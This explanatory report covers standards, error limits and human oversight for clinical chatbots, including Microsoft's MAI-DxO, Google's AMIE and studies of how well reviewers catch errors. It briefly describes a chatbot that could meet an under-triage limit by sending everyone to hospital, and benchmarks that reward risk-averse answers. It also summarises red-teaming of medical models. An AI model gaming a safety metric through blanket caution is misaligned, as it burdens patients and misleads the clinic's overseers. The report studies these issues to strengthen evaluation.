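Perfection is a workable standard where a record settles the correct answer, such as the time of an appointment, and checking the chatbot's answer doesn't require a study of human performance. It works less well where competent clinicians disagree. In *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), clinicians rated the same model-written texts, and their average agreement was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Requiring perfection could also exclude a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the job.

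The average clinician's performance is a less demanding standard. Researchers can measure it once, regulators can apply it everywhere, and it reflects the care that patients generally receive. But the average depends on which clinicians the researchers recruit and what resources those clinicians can use.

Comparing a chatbot with the clinician who is actually available is closer to the choice a clinic faces than comparing it with a rested specialist. Late on a Friday afternoon, the alternative to the chatbot's draft may be a tired nurse with sixty messages left. But this standard drops as staffing gets worse, so a clinic that overworks its nurses would give its chatbot an easier standard to meet.

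Some people would otherwise get no care, and for them a mediocre chatbot may be an improvement. But a company can easily abuse this comparison by claiming, without checking, that its users have nowhere else to go. They may have a pharmacist, a telephone advice line or a search engine. In the trial in which laypeople used chatbots, the control group did just as well with sources they chose themselves. Bad advice can also be worse than none if it persuades someone to stay at home.

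The example clinic's fallback is to have nurses write the replies themselves, so their work is the natural comparison. The clinic could mix a few hundred nurse-written replies with chatbot drafts and have graders score them without knowing which is which. It should also set a fixed limit on serious errors, so that the standard doesn't fall if understaffing makes the nurses' replies worse.

### How the comparator changed Microsoft's result

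Microsoft published a study in Science in October 2026 that shows how much depends on this choice. In its system, MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of medical characters who discuss the case and choose the next question or test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier preprint on the system, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the machine starts with very little information, asks questions, orders tests at a price, and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for any test that the original case did not describe. Another program, the Judge, scores the diagnosis.

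MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of these cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026) gives the first result as a ratio of about 2.3 to one, and adds one of about 3.7 to one against doctors who consulted no outside sources. The second ratio implies that those doctors scored roughly 22%. Access to books and the internet seems to have raised the doctors' scores by around 14 percentage points, which narrowed the machine's lead. The 2025 version of the study had only the comparison with doctors who lacked that access. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors'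 diagnoses by far* recounts that Microsoft then advertised a system four times better than experienced doctors. The 21 doctors in that comparison scored about 20% and could not use search engines or textbooks or ask a colleague.

The 2026 comparison also did not include specialists. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that cases this hard usually go to specialists or a team. The comparison therefore gives little indication of whether the system would outperform a teaching hospital's staff, though it is rather more informative for a lone general practitioner several hours from the nearest specialist.

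Buyers may also forget to compare the product with the plain model it is built on. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases by itself. Microsoft's panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests, but made no significant difference to the emergency cases. Inc. Russia reports that the newer GPT-5.5 solved only 72% of the hard cases without the panel and nearly 87% with it. A newer model can evidently do worse on the same task, so a standard has to apply to a named version and configuration.

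The emergency cases are less typical than they sound. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they all came from patients who were admitted to the hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that the set excludes direct admissions to intensive care. It therefore omits patients who were sent home, including any whose serious illness was mistaken for indigestion. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records in the wider collection and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records are wrong nearly as often, some correct answers were marked wrong and vice versa.

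The gap between the system and the generalists is still too large for these flaws to explain easily, and it is good evidence that the system diagnoses written cases better than a generalist working alone. The study didn't test whether the resulting treatment would have been safe or whether any patient would have done better. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich of Mount Sinai made a similar point about another diagnostic study. He said that reaching a tricky final diagnosis is not the same as improving care, where outcomes are "much more subtle and perhaps more diverse". Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care. NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* says the next test will be triage in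 emergency waiting rooms, which is much closer to the chest-pain message in the clinic's portal.

### What average accuracy conceals

A score of 83.2% means that about 51 of the 304 hard cases were wrong, and all the errors are weighted equally in the score, regardless of how much harm each might have caused.

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for rare failures by giving 11 models 690 medical scenarios, many with misleading wording, missing context or conflicting details. They scored each response from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 and never fell below 0.53. Which of the two a hospital would choose therefore depends on whether it sets its standard by average or worst-case performance.

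One bad response in 690 is weak grounds for preferring GPT-3.5, since a second run might produce a different lowest score. The results also call for caution because the researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI, and used GPT-5, one of the models being tested, for the first round of scoring. Newer models have since replaced most of the 11 tested. These limitations do not make the average an adequate measure of safety.

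The study's human review of the automated scores is more useful to a clinic. Reviewers checked 760 responses, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned safety-critical cases such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where the automated scorer had tended to overrate sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. To catch such replies, the clinic needs to count omissions separately and give graders a list of what a safe reply must contain before they start reading.

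The performance standard should limit the share of real emergencies that the chatbot rates as less urgent than they are, which clinicians call under-triage. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If 10 of 1,000 messages describe a true emergency, a chatbot that labels every message routine is 99% accurate but misses all ten. Mourão and Juliasse make under-triage the main safety metric in their worked example of a triage chatbot, and would have the hospital measure it on local patients before launch.

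A chatbot could meet a limit on under-triage simply by sending everybody to hospital. Existing tests may encourage this. Bedi and colleagues observe that HealthBench, a widely used set of 5,000 health conversations, rewards exhaustive and risk-averse answers. The clinic should therefore also limit how often the chatbot sends people to the emergency department unnecessarily.

Subgroups also need their own figures. Suppose a chatbot replies to 1,000 patients and makes 20 serious errors, an overall rate of 2%. If 9 of those errors are in replies to the 900 patients who write in their first language and 11 are in replies to the other 100, the rates for the two groups are 1% and 11%. Feier and colleagues found 10–20% more error on questions of fairness when they changed a patient's demographic details, and their reviewers found models changing a recommendation for no clinical reason. Setting a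 limit for each large subgroup would expose such differences, though a small clinic may need months to collect enough messages from some groups.

### Matching the metric to the job

The right metrics also depend on what the chatbot is allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical uses into four levels, L0 to L3, and proposes different measurements for each. Problems at one level carry over to the levels above it.

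| Level | What the chatbot does | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Gives general information | Explains what an MRI scan is | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| L1 | Extracts or summarises records | Lists medicines from a discharge note | Missing items, and whether each statement traces to its source |
| L2 | Advises on a particular patient | Judges whether this patient needs an MRI | Consistent reasoning, reliable confidence, breaches of guidelines and contraindications |
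| L3 | Prepares actions for a person to approve | Drafts an order and queues it for sign-off | Whether the whole task succeeds, whether each action is correct, and whether the log is complete |

Most of the clinic's drafts about medicines are at L2, because they apply to one patient. If the chatbot looks up the calendar and queues a new appointment for approval, it is working at L3, although the possible harm is small. A reply about chest pain is only at L2, but an error in it could kill someone. The autonomy level is therefore a good guide to what the clinic should measure, but the harm rating has to determine how strict the limit is.

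### What existing tests can supply

A clinic can't take its error rates from published scores on medical examinations. Models score about 99% on MedQA, a set of licensing-style questions, but each question summarizes the relevant facts. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told reporters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary".

Bedi and colleagues built MedHELM, a suite of tests based on medical work rather than examination questions. With 29 clinicians, they listed 121 tasks in five categories: decision support, note writing, patient communication, research and administration. They then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the list, including 12 new ones based on health records. Models had to extract facts from clinical notes, calculate medical values, assign billing codes and turn a researcher's question into a database query. The nine models tested, which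 are now outdated, scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on patient communication but only between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration, a weakness few people would have predicted from the examination results.

A clinic can use MedHELM to shortlist models, but a score of 0.89 for patient communication does not mean that 89% of replies are safe to send. Three language models graded the free-text answers. Their agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly better than the clinicians' agreement with each other. Bedi and colleagues call this agreement good, but the 0.47 estimate is based on 56 texts, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.69.

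Studies in real care would be better evidence, but few exist. Mourão and Juliasse cite a systematic review in Nature Medicine that counted 4,609 clinical studies. Only 1,048 of them (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. More recent work in rehabilitation looks similar. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, which searched up to July 2026, included 43 publications, of which two were randomised trials and 31 were descriptive studies or benchmark tests.

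Even a large trial may not measure the rate of serious errors, which a safety standard limits. Mourão and Juliasse describe a trial that randomised 2,069 patients to test a chatbot that prepared them for a specialist's appointment. Average consultation time fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, and patients found communication easier. These gains are worthwhile, but neither measures how often serious errors occur. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models, judged the evidence highly uncertain, and called for trials in real workflows that put safety and error measures first.

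For now, the clinic has to measure the chatbot's error rate itself. It can run the chatbot in the background for several weeks while nurses answer messages as usual, and grade its unsent drafts.

### How many serious errors to tolerate

A usable error limit needs a definition of an error, a point at which the clinic counts errors, and the number of replies they are counted against. The example clinic sets its limit at one seriously wrong reply reaching a patient per 1,000 replies sent. It counts a reply as seriously wrong if the reply contains an error or omission that is clinically significant under the clinic's existing definition.

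Before review, the chatbot's drafts contain 20 such errors per 1,000, which is 20 times what the standard allows. The clinic can still use the chatbot if nurses catch and correct 19 of every 20 errors, a detection rate of 95%. The clinic could also stop using the chatbot for messages it handles badly, so that nurses have fewer errors to catch.

The clinic has to choose the limit of one seriously wrong reply per 1,000 itself, since no study establishes that figure. It should first work out how many patients the limit would affect. At 1,000 replies a week, about 52 patients a year would receive a seriously wrong reply. The clinic should then compare the limit with the error rate of nurses working without the chatbot. If nurses send three seriously wrong replies per 1,000, a chatbot that met the limit would reduce the number of patients who receive one by about 104 a year. If nurses send one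 per 2,000, a chatbot that only just met the limit would double the number of errors, and the clinic should tighten the limit.

A single limit for all messages would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Most wrong appointment times are not serious, and the clinic might accept ten per 1,000 appointment replies because patients phone and staff rebook them. In triage, however, if 50 of the week's 1,000 messages described a possible emergency and the one permitted error always fell among them, the clinic would meet its overall limit while giving one urgent patient in 50 a seriously wrong reply.

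Urgent messages therefore need a much lower limit, perhaps one serious error in 10,000. At 50 a week, the clinic would take nearly four years to receive 10,000 of them, so it could not tell soon enough from its own records whether the chatbot met the limit. Several clinics could pool their results. A clinic on its own should send urgent messages straight to a nurse if it cannot check the limit.

### Letting the chatbot defer

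Sending urgent messages to a nurse is a crude form of selective answering, in which the model answers only when its estimated risk of error is low enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard terms. For each question *x*, the system computes an uncertainty score *s(x)*. It answers if *s(x)* ≤ *τ*, a threshold that the operator chooses, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those questions, which here is the share of answers that are seriously wrong. Lowering *τ* usually reduces the risk, but also the coverage.

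The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for 10,000 messages, which is ten weeks of the clinic's messages. The last column gives the number of errors nurses would have to catch to leave no more than one error per 1,000 messages sent.

| Threshold | Drafts written | Coverage | Serious errors in drafts | Selective risk | Errors nurses must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | 190 of 200 |
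| Loose | 8,000 | 80% | 48 | 0.6% | 40 of 48 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.2% | 5 of 10 |
| Strict | 3,000 | 30% | 3 | 0.1% | None |

With the strict threshold, the drafts meet the limit before anyone reads them, but nurses have to write 7,000 replies themselves. The loose threshold leaves them far fewer replies to write, but they have to catch five errors in six instead of 19 in 20. The better choice depends on how well the nurses catch errors, which the clinic also has to measure.

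Ye and colleagues would rather have a system that is 99% accurate on 20% of cases than one that is 80% accurate on 80%. Out of 1,000 cases, the first system answers 200 and gets two wrong, while the second answers 800 and gets 160 wrong, with no indication of which. The preference makes sense where someone can take the 800 cases that the first system declines. Even the first system's 1% error rate would be ten times the clinic's limit if all its errors were serious.

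An uncertainty score is useful only if it identifies the dangerous drafts, and Ye and colleagues report that it often doesn't. Simple scores, based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, correlate only weakly with error. More elaborate scores, such as those based on whether several generated answers agree in meaning, do better but take more computation and vary in reliability from task to task. Researchers have seldom studied calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in medicine. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites an earlier review of 519 evaluations, of which 95.4% centred on accuracy and only 1.2% examined calibration.

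A threshold can also go out of date. Developers usually tune it on past cases, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which uses this method, claims no guarantee for the resulting risk if the cases change. A threshold that a clinic set using summer messages might let through more errors in January, when influenza is circulating.

Deferral may also affect some groups more than others. If the chatbot's confidence is lower for messages in imperfect English, the people who write them will wait longer for a nurse, so the clinic should report coverage as well as risk for each group. Where people have no nurse to fall back on, every deferral leaves them with whatever they would have done without the chatbot, so its operator has to count the useful answers it withholds as well as the errors it avoids.

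## Deciding when a person checks the output

Nurses have to remove 19 of the 20 serious errors in every 1,000 drafts to meet the example clinic's limit. What they can do about an error depends on when they see it. A nurse who reads a draft before it goes out can correct it, but one who reads it the next morning may have to telephone a patient who has already stopped taking a medicine.

Checking 1,000 drafts a week at one minute each also takes about 17 hours, nearly half of one nurse's working week. A health system with Stanford's volume of roughly 19,000 message threads a week would need about eight full-time nurses for the same work. The clinic has to decide which drafts a person should check and whether the patient should wait for the check.

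### Six options

Silent running, with the drafts hidden from staff, lets the clinic measure its error rate without any draft reaching a patient. The nurses still write every reply, and someone also has to grade the drafts, which takes 25 hours for 500 drafts at three minutes each. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that silent running can't show whether care would improve once staff act on the output. It suits any use whose error rate the clinic does not yet know. Graders will occasionally find that a hidden draft recognised an emergency the nurse's reply missed, so the clinic should grade promptly and decide beforehand who will phone the patient.

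With review before release, a nurse reads every draft before the patient sees it and can correct any error he or she notices. Patients may wait longer for replies, since a draft written on Friday evening waits until Monday unless someone works the weekend. The clinic still saves time if a draft takes one minute to read and a reply takes three minutes to write from scratch, because 1,000 replies then take about 17 hours instead of 50. But if those 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors, nurses spend 50 minutes reading for each error present. That time is easier to justify when the error is a missed heart attack than when it is the wrong car park. K Health, a virtual clinic, uses review before release. Its chatbot interviews the patient, but a physician must approve every prescription, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues,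 2025).

Review after release takes the same 17 hours, plus the time spent undoing mistakes, but the patient gets an answer at once. The nurse can prevent harm only by reviewing the reply and reaching the patient before the harm occurs. That leaves plenty of time to correct a wrong date for an appointment next month, but someone must read advice to double tonight's dose within minutes. At Alan Health, a French telehealth company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Alan excludes high-risk conversations from the service. Fast review also limits the chatbot to the hours when doctors are working, which removes much of the reason for having one.

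Escalation of exceptions sends a person only the cases that meet a stated condition. If a clinic's chatbot escalates 150 of 1,000 messages and a nurse spends four minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. The nurse can prevent errors in those 150 but won't see a confident mistake in the other 850. The chatbot's own confidence may be a poor condition for escalation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) found no association between the confidence and accuracy of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, although its confidence rose as the conversation went on. Conditions based on what the patient wrote, such as any mention of bleeding, are cruder but don't require the chatbot to recognise its own mistakes.

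Escalation works well when someone with more expertise is available. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp, and when it has no answer, nurse-midwives vote on one. Escalation also changes the reviewers' job. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and lets their skills decline. This is an opinion paper, but the clinic's 10 hours could easily become 15 if every escalated message is difficult.

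In sampled review, a nurse checks a set share of drafts. A random 5% of the clinic's drafts is 50 a week, which take 50 minutes to check. On average the sample contains one of the 20 errors, and about a third of the time it contains none, so sampling prevents very little. It is useful for finding patterns and estimating the error rate, though it does this slowly when errors are rare. If one dangerous reply goes out each week, the clinic needs about 14 weeks of sampling to have an even chance of seeing one. Checking more drafts about blood thinners would find more of the dangerous errors per hour, but only the random part of the sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

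Finally, staff can supervise the system without reviewing individual cases. They watch totals such as message volume, escalations, complaints and emergency visits, and can switch the chatbot off. This takes a few hours a week, however many messages the chatbot handles. Staff can detect a broken link to the booking system within a day, but an isolated wrong answer won't show up in the totals unless the patient complains. Someone must still resolve escalated cases, so Poursoltan and colleagues advise measuring how much follow-up people do after automation.

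The table matches the options to the harm rating and the measured performance.

| Option | Staff time per 1,000 drafts | Possible harm | Performance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Writing every reply, plus grading | Any | None yet |
| Review before release | About 17 hours | Medium or high | Few enough errors for reviewers to bring within the limit |
| Review after release | About 17 hours, plus corrections | Low or medium, if slow to develop | Close to the limit before review |
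| Escalation of exceptions | About 10 hours | Medium, with high-risk messages always escalated | Within the limit on messages not escalated, and few missed escalations |
| Sampled review | 50 minutes for a 5% sample | Low | Within the limit without review |
| Supervision of the system only | None per draft | Low and easily reversed | Within the limit over a long period |

An institution does not have to move from one row of the table to the next. Poursoltan and colleagues hold that more automation is not necessarily the goal, and that for many uses a person may keep approving every output indefinitely.

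### Google's AMIE as a worked design

A single use can also combine several options. Google researchers built a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that talks to patients freely but leaves the medical advice to a physician. Vedadi and colleagues describe four steps.

1. The chatbot takes the patient's history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses, asks questions that would tell them apart, and reads a summary back for the patient to correct.
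2. A second program screens each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient, the program rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
3. A third program writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft on one screen, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

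The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the physician need not be present during the conversation. The physician still reviews the advice before it is released. Poursoltan and colleagues instead use "asynchronous" for review that follows an action, so a hospital policy that uses the word should state whether review happens before or after the patient receives the output.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took histories under the same ban on individual advice. Experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Evaluators found no individual advice in 90% of AMIE's conversations, about the same as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 72% for the early-career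 physicians. This result depends on what counts as individual advice, which is hard to define. Three raters who labelled earlier AMIE dialogues for medical advice agreed only 80% of the time, so anyone who copies the rule will need to supply examples along with the definition.

The reviewing physicians sent AMIE's message, edited or unedited, in 93.3% of scenarios, but this is a rate of agreement, not accuracy. Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. The saving is useful but modest, and it suggests that the clinic's one minute per draft may be optimistic for anything complicated. The physicians reported that reviewing took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

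The physicians' edits did not reliably help. Editing failed to improve the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators thought that the physicians had edited the patient message inappropriately, or failed to make a needed edit, in 43.3% of cases. Editing did improve the follow-up recommendations, and interviews and case reviews indicated that the physicians consistently corrected invented details. Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor result: the physicians had no training in the task, they could not contact the patient directly, and the scoring may have missed the value of added safety warnings. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a physician who signs off on a chatbot's advice has improved it.

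Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later tried AMIE with 100 real patients who had urgent-care appointments. They gave the chatbot more freedom and supervised it much more closely. AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses directly with the patient, while an internist watched the whole conversation by screen-sharing. The internist would stop the conversation if someone was in danger, the AI distressed the patient, clinical harm seemed possible, or the patient asked. Brodeur and colleagues report that nobody had to stop a conversation, but supervisors stepped in with a comment three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

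This is encouraging, but zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Watching a conversation live takes at least as long as the conversation, so this supervision is reasonable for an early trial but makes very little sense as a permanent arrangement. The asynchronous design could save time, but the only evidence for it comes from actors.

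### Must a clinician approve every decision?

According to the AMA's announcement of its June 2026 policy, AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the AMA's John Whyte asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte also denies that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

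A framework the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society issued in August is less absolute. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, it gives physicians a role in deciding which areas of practice can be digitised and which must stay under their oversight. Its stated objective is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

AMIA wants people with the right expertise to make final clinical choices. But its *Proposed Policy Positions* warn that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has limited information in any one interaction. AMIA asks for the strictest regulatory scrutiny of fully autonomous tools but does not call for a ban.

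EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, in which 99% of respondents said physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey is good evidence of what doctors will accept, but it doesn't show that having doctors approve these recommendations makes patients safer.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors made the opposing case in JAMA in August 2026. They argued that once AI consistently outperforms doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct it is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" cognitive medical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that one co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the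 online clinic Curai Health and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

The best-known trial cited for this view is now dated. In 2024, Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores. Physicians who had it scored a median of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

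Later trials have had better results from combining doctors with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) mentions one that found a modest improvement and others in which the gains seemed to depend on training the doctors or structuring the collaboration. In the paper's own experiment, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without, and consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, which favors the assistant in the comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. Because the experiment compared doctors with and without AI, it supports giving doctors the assistant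 but doesn't show whether a doctor's involvement is necessary.

Two pooled analyses provide more direct evidence on that question. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is milder because it implies that the physician's involvement wasted time, but not that it did damage.

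Emanuel's group gives two reasons a person might lower the score. People tend to distrust algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and experts distrust it most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to correct it.

Whyte objects that many of the studies are simulations or unblinded, and that not all support the thesis. Emanuel's group concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that in a few recent studies doctors alone did at least as well as AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, compares such tests to licensing examinations, which isolate reasoning from the rest of clinical practice.

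Some evidence comes from real patients. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 online visits in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Software questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and physicians who had access to its recommendations then made worse ones. This is the most relevant study they cite, but Brodeur and colleagues describe it as retrospective, and the software as a set of conventional machine-learning models combined with rules, not a language model. The physicians also may not have read the recommendations available to them. In the AMIE clinic study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to read the chatbot's transcript or summary before the appointment.

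Waiting for a doctor can harm patients. In a 2023 randomised trial that Medical Economics cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin follows fairly explicit rules, so the result supports automating similar tasks more than automating diagnosis.

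The two sides also disagree about whether AI can get the facts from patients. Whyte points to the experiment in which laypeople using chatbots did no better than a control group. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that its participants were relaying somebody else's case and sometimes garbled it, for example by turning the worst headache of the patient's life into a "bad headache". The criticism is fair and weakens the experiment as evidence about people describing their own symptoms. But it doesn't refute the point made by Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, that patients often don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that AMIE took better histories than physicians did, but it took them from actors playing patients.

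Average scores can also hide what a reviewer contributes. A nurse who makes ten good drafts slightly worse, but stops another that would have kept a patient with a heart attack at home, may lower the average and still make patients safer. In the AMIE clinic study, blinded evaluators rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective than the chatbot's, but no safer. The physicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading the record.

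Wachter accepts that doctors sometimes get in the way of a correct answer, but thinks Emanuel's group undervalues the rest of a doctor's job. He compares doctors to doormen, who turned out to do much more than open doors when automatic doors were supposed to replace them. This is a good reason to keep doctors in medicine, but a weaker reason to have them approve every message, since a doctor who approves 200 drafts has less time to explain a bad prognosis.

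The evidence supports testing each task three ways, with the chatbot alone, the clinician alone, and the clinician editing the chatbot's draft. It doesn't support a universal rule in either direction. The example clinic could run this test by adding nurse-edited drafts to its blind comparison of nurses' replies with the chatbot's. The graders should also decide who was right whenever a nurse and the chatbot disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of hospital quality measures in which human error explained nearly half of such disagreements.

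### Assigning the clinic's messages

Until it has those results, the clinic should keep reviewing every draft that contains clinical advice before release, because unreviewed drafts don't meet its error limit. The AMA and AMIA would presumably approve of this, but their positions concern clinical decisions and so don't apply to moving a routine appointment.

Suppose that the week's 1,000 messages consist of 600 about appointments, 350 about medicines and 50 that might describe an emergency.

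- Possible emergencies go straight to a nurse, who replies without a draft. The chatbot can run silently on these messages, so that the clinic learns how it would have done. Someone has to watch this queue whenever the portal is open, or the portal must tell patients to telephone instead.
- Replies about medicines get review before release. Any mention of a warning sign, such as bleeding, moves the message to the emergency queue.
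- Routine appointment replies go out at once if silent running has shown that they meet their own, looser limit, and a nurse checks a random 10%. Replies about urgent scans or referrals get review before release, because a wrong date could delay a diagnosis.

The appointment rule is safe only if the sorting works. Staff at Beth Israel screened AMIE's patients by the recorded reason for their visit, but two of the 114 who began a conversation still wanted to discuss pregnancy or mental health, topics the study excluded. The clinic therefore needs its check for warning words as well as a menu, and a nurse has to read every message first until the clinic has tested that check.

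If few appointment messages concern urgent scans, this plan takes about as long as spending one minute on every message. Nurses spend five minutes on each possible emergency (250 minutes in total), two minutes on each medicine reply (700 minutes), and one minute on each of 60 sampled appointment replies (60 minutes). The total is 1,010 minutes, or about 17 hours. Compared with universal review, nurses have twice as long for each medicine reply and five times as long for a patient with chest pain.

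## Making sure the check catches errors

In the example clinic, nurses read every draft about medicines before it goes out. This protects patients only if the nurses notice what is wrong. The detection rate is the share of the chatbot's serious errors that reviewers notice and correct, and residual error is what still takes effect after review:

residual error = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

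If 2% of the chatbot's drafts are seriously wrong and the clinic's limit is 0.1%, nurses must catch 95% of the errors. If they catch only a third, about 13 seriously wrong replies will remain in a week of 1,000 messages (2% × 2/3). At that detection rate, the clinic would meet its limit only if the chatbot erred in at most 0.15% of drafts.

The formula holds only if reviewers never make a draft worse. If nurses introduced a serious error into one in 500 of the 980 sound drafts, they would add about two serious errors a week and exceed the limit even if they caught all of the chatbot's errors. This could easily happen, since the physicians who edited AMIE's diagnoses made them worse in about a fifth of scenarios. A nurse who corrects 19 wrong appointment times but misses one heart attack also has a 95% detection rate, so the clinic needs a separate rate for each kind of message.

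Software can easily record the agreement rate, which is the share of drafts that reviewers accept, but this rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors. If 2% of drafts contained serious errors and nurses changed only those, a nurse who caught every error would accept 98% of drafts, and a nurse who approved everything without reading would accept 100%.

### How many errors reviewers catch

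A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, comes closest to the clinic's situation. Twenty primary-care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before "sending". On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem.

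Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. If a clinic surveys its reviewers to find out whether review is working, they will probably say it is, even if they are missing errors.

The simulation tested only 20 doctors, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and real reviewers may know the patient, which could help them catch errors. But 22% of the drafts in the simulation contained serious errors, compared with 2% in the clinic. Reviewers who see errors less often have less reason to stay alert, so real reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

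Doctors also follow wrong advice about diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's genuine recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the genuine advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the scores cover all six cases and the planted errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on each flawed case was about twice as large.

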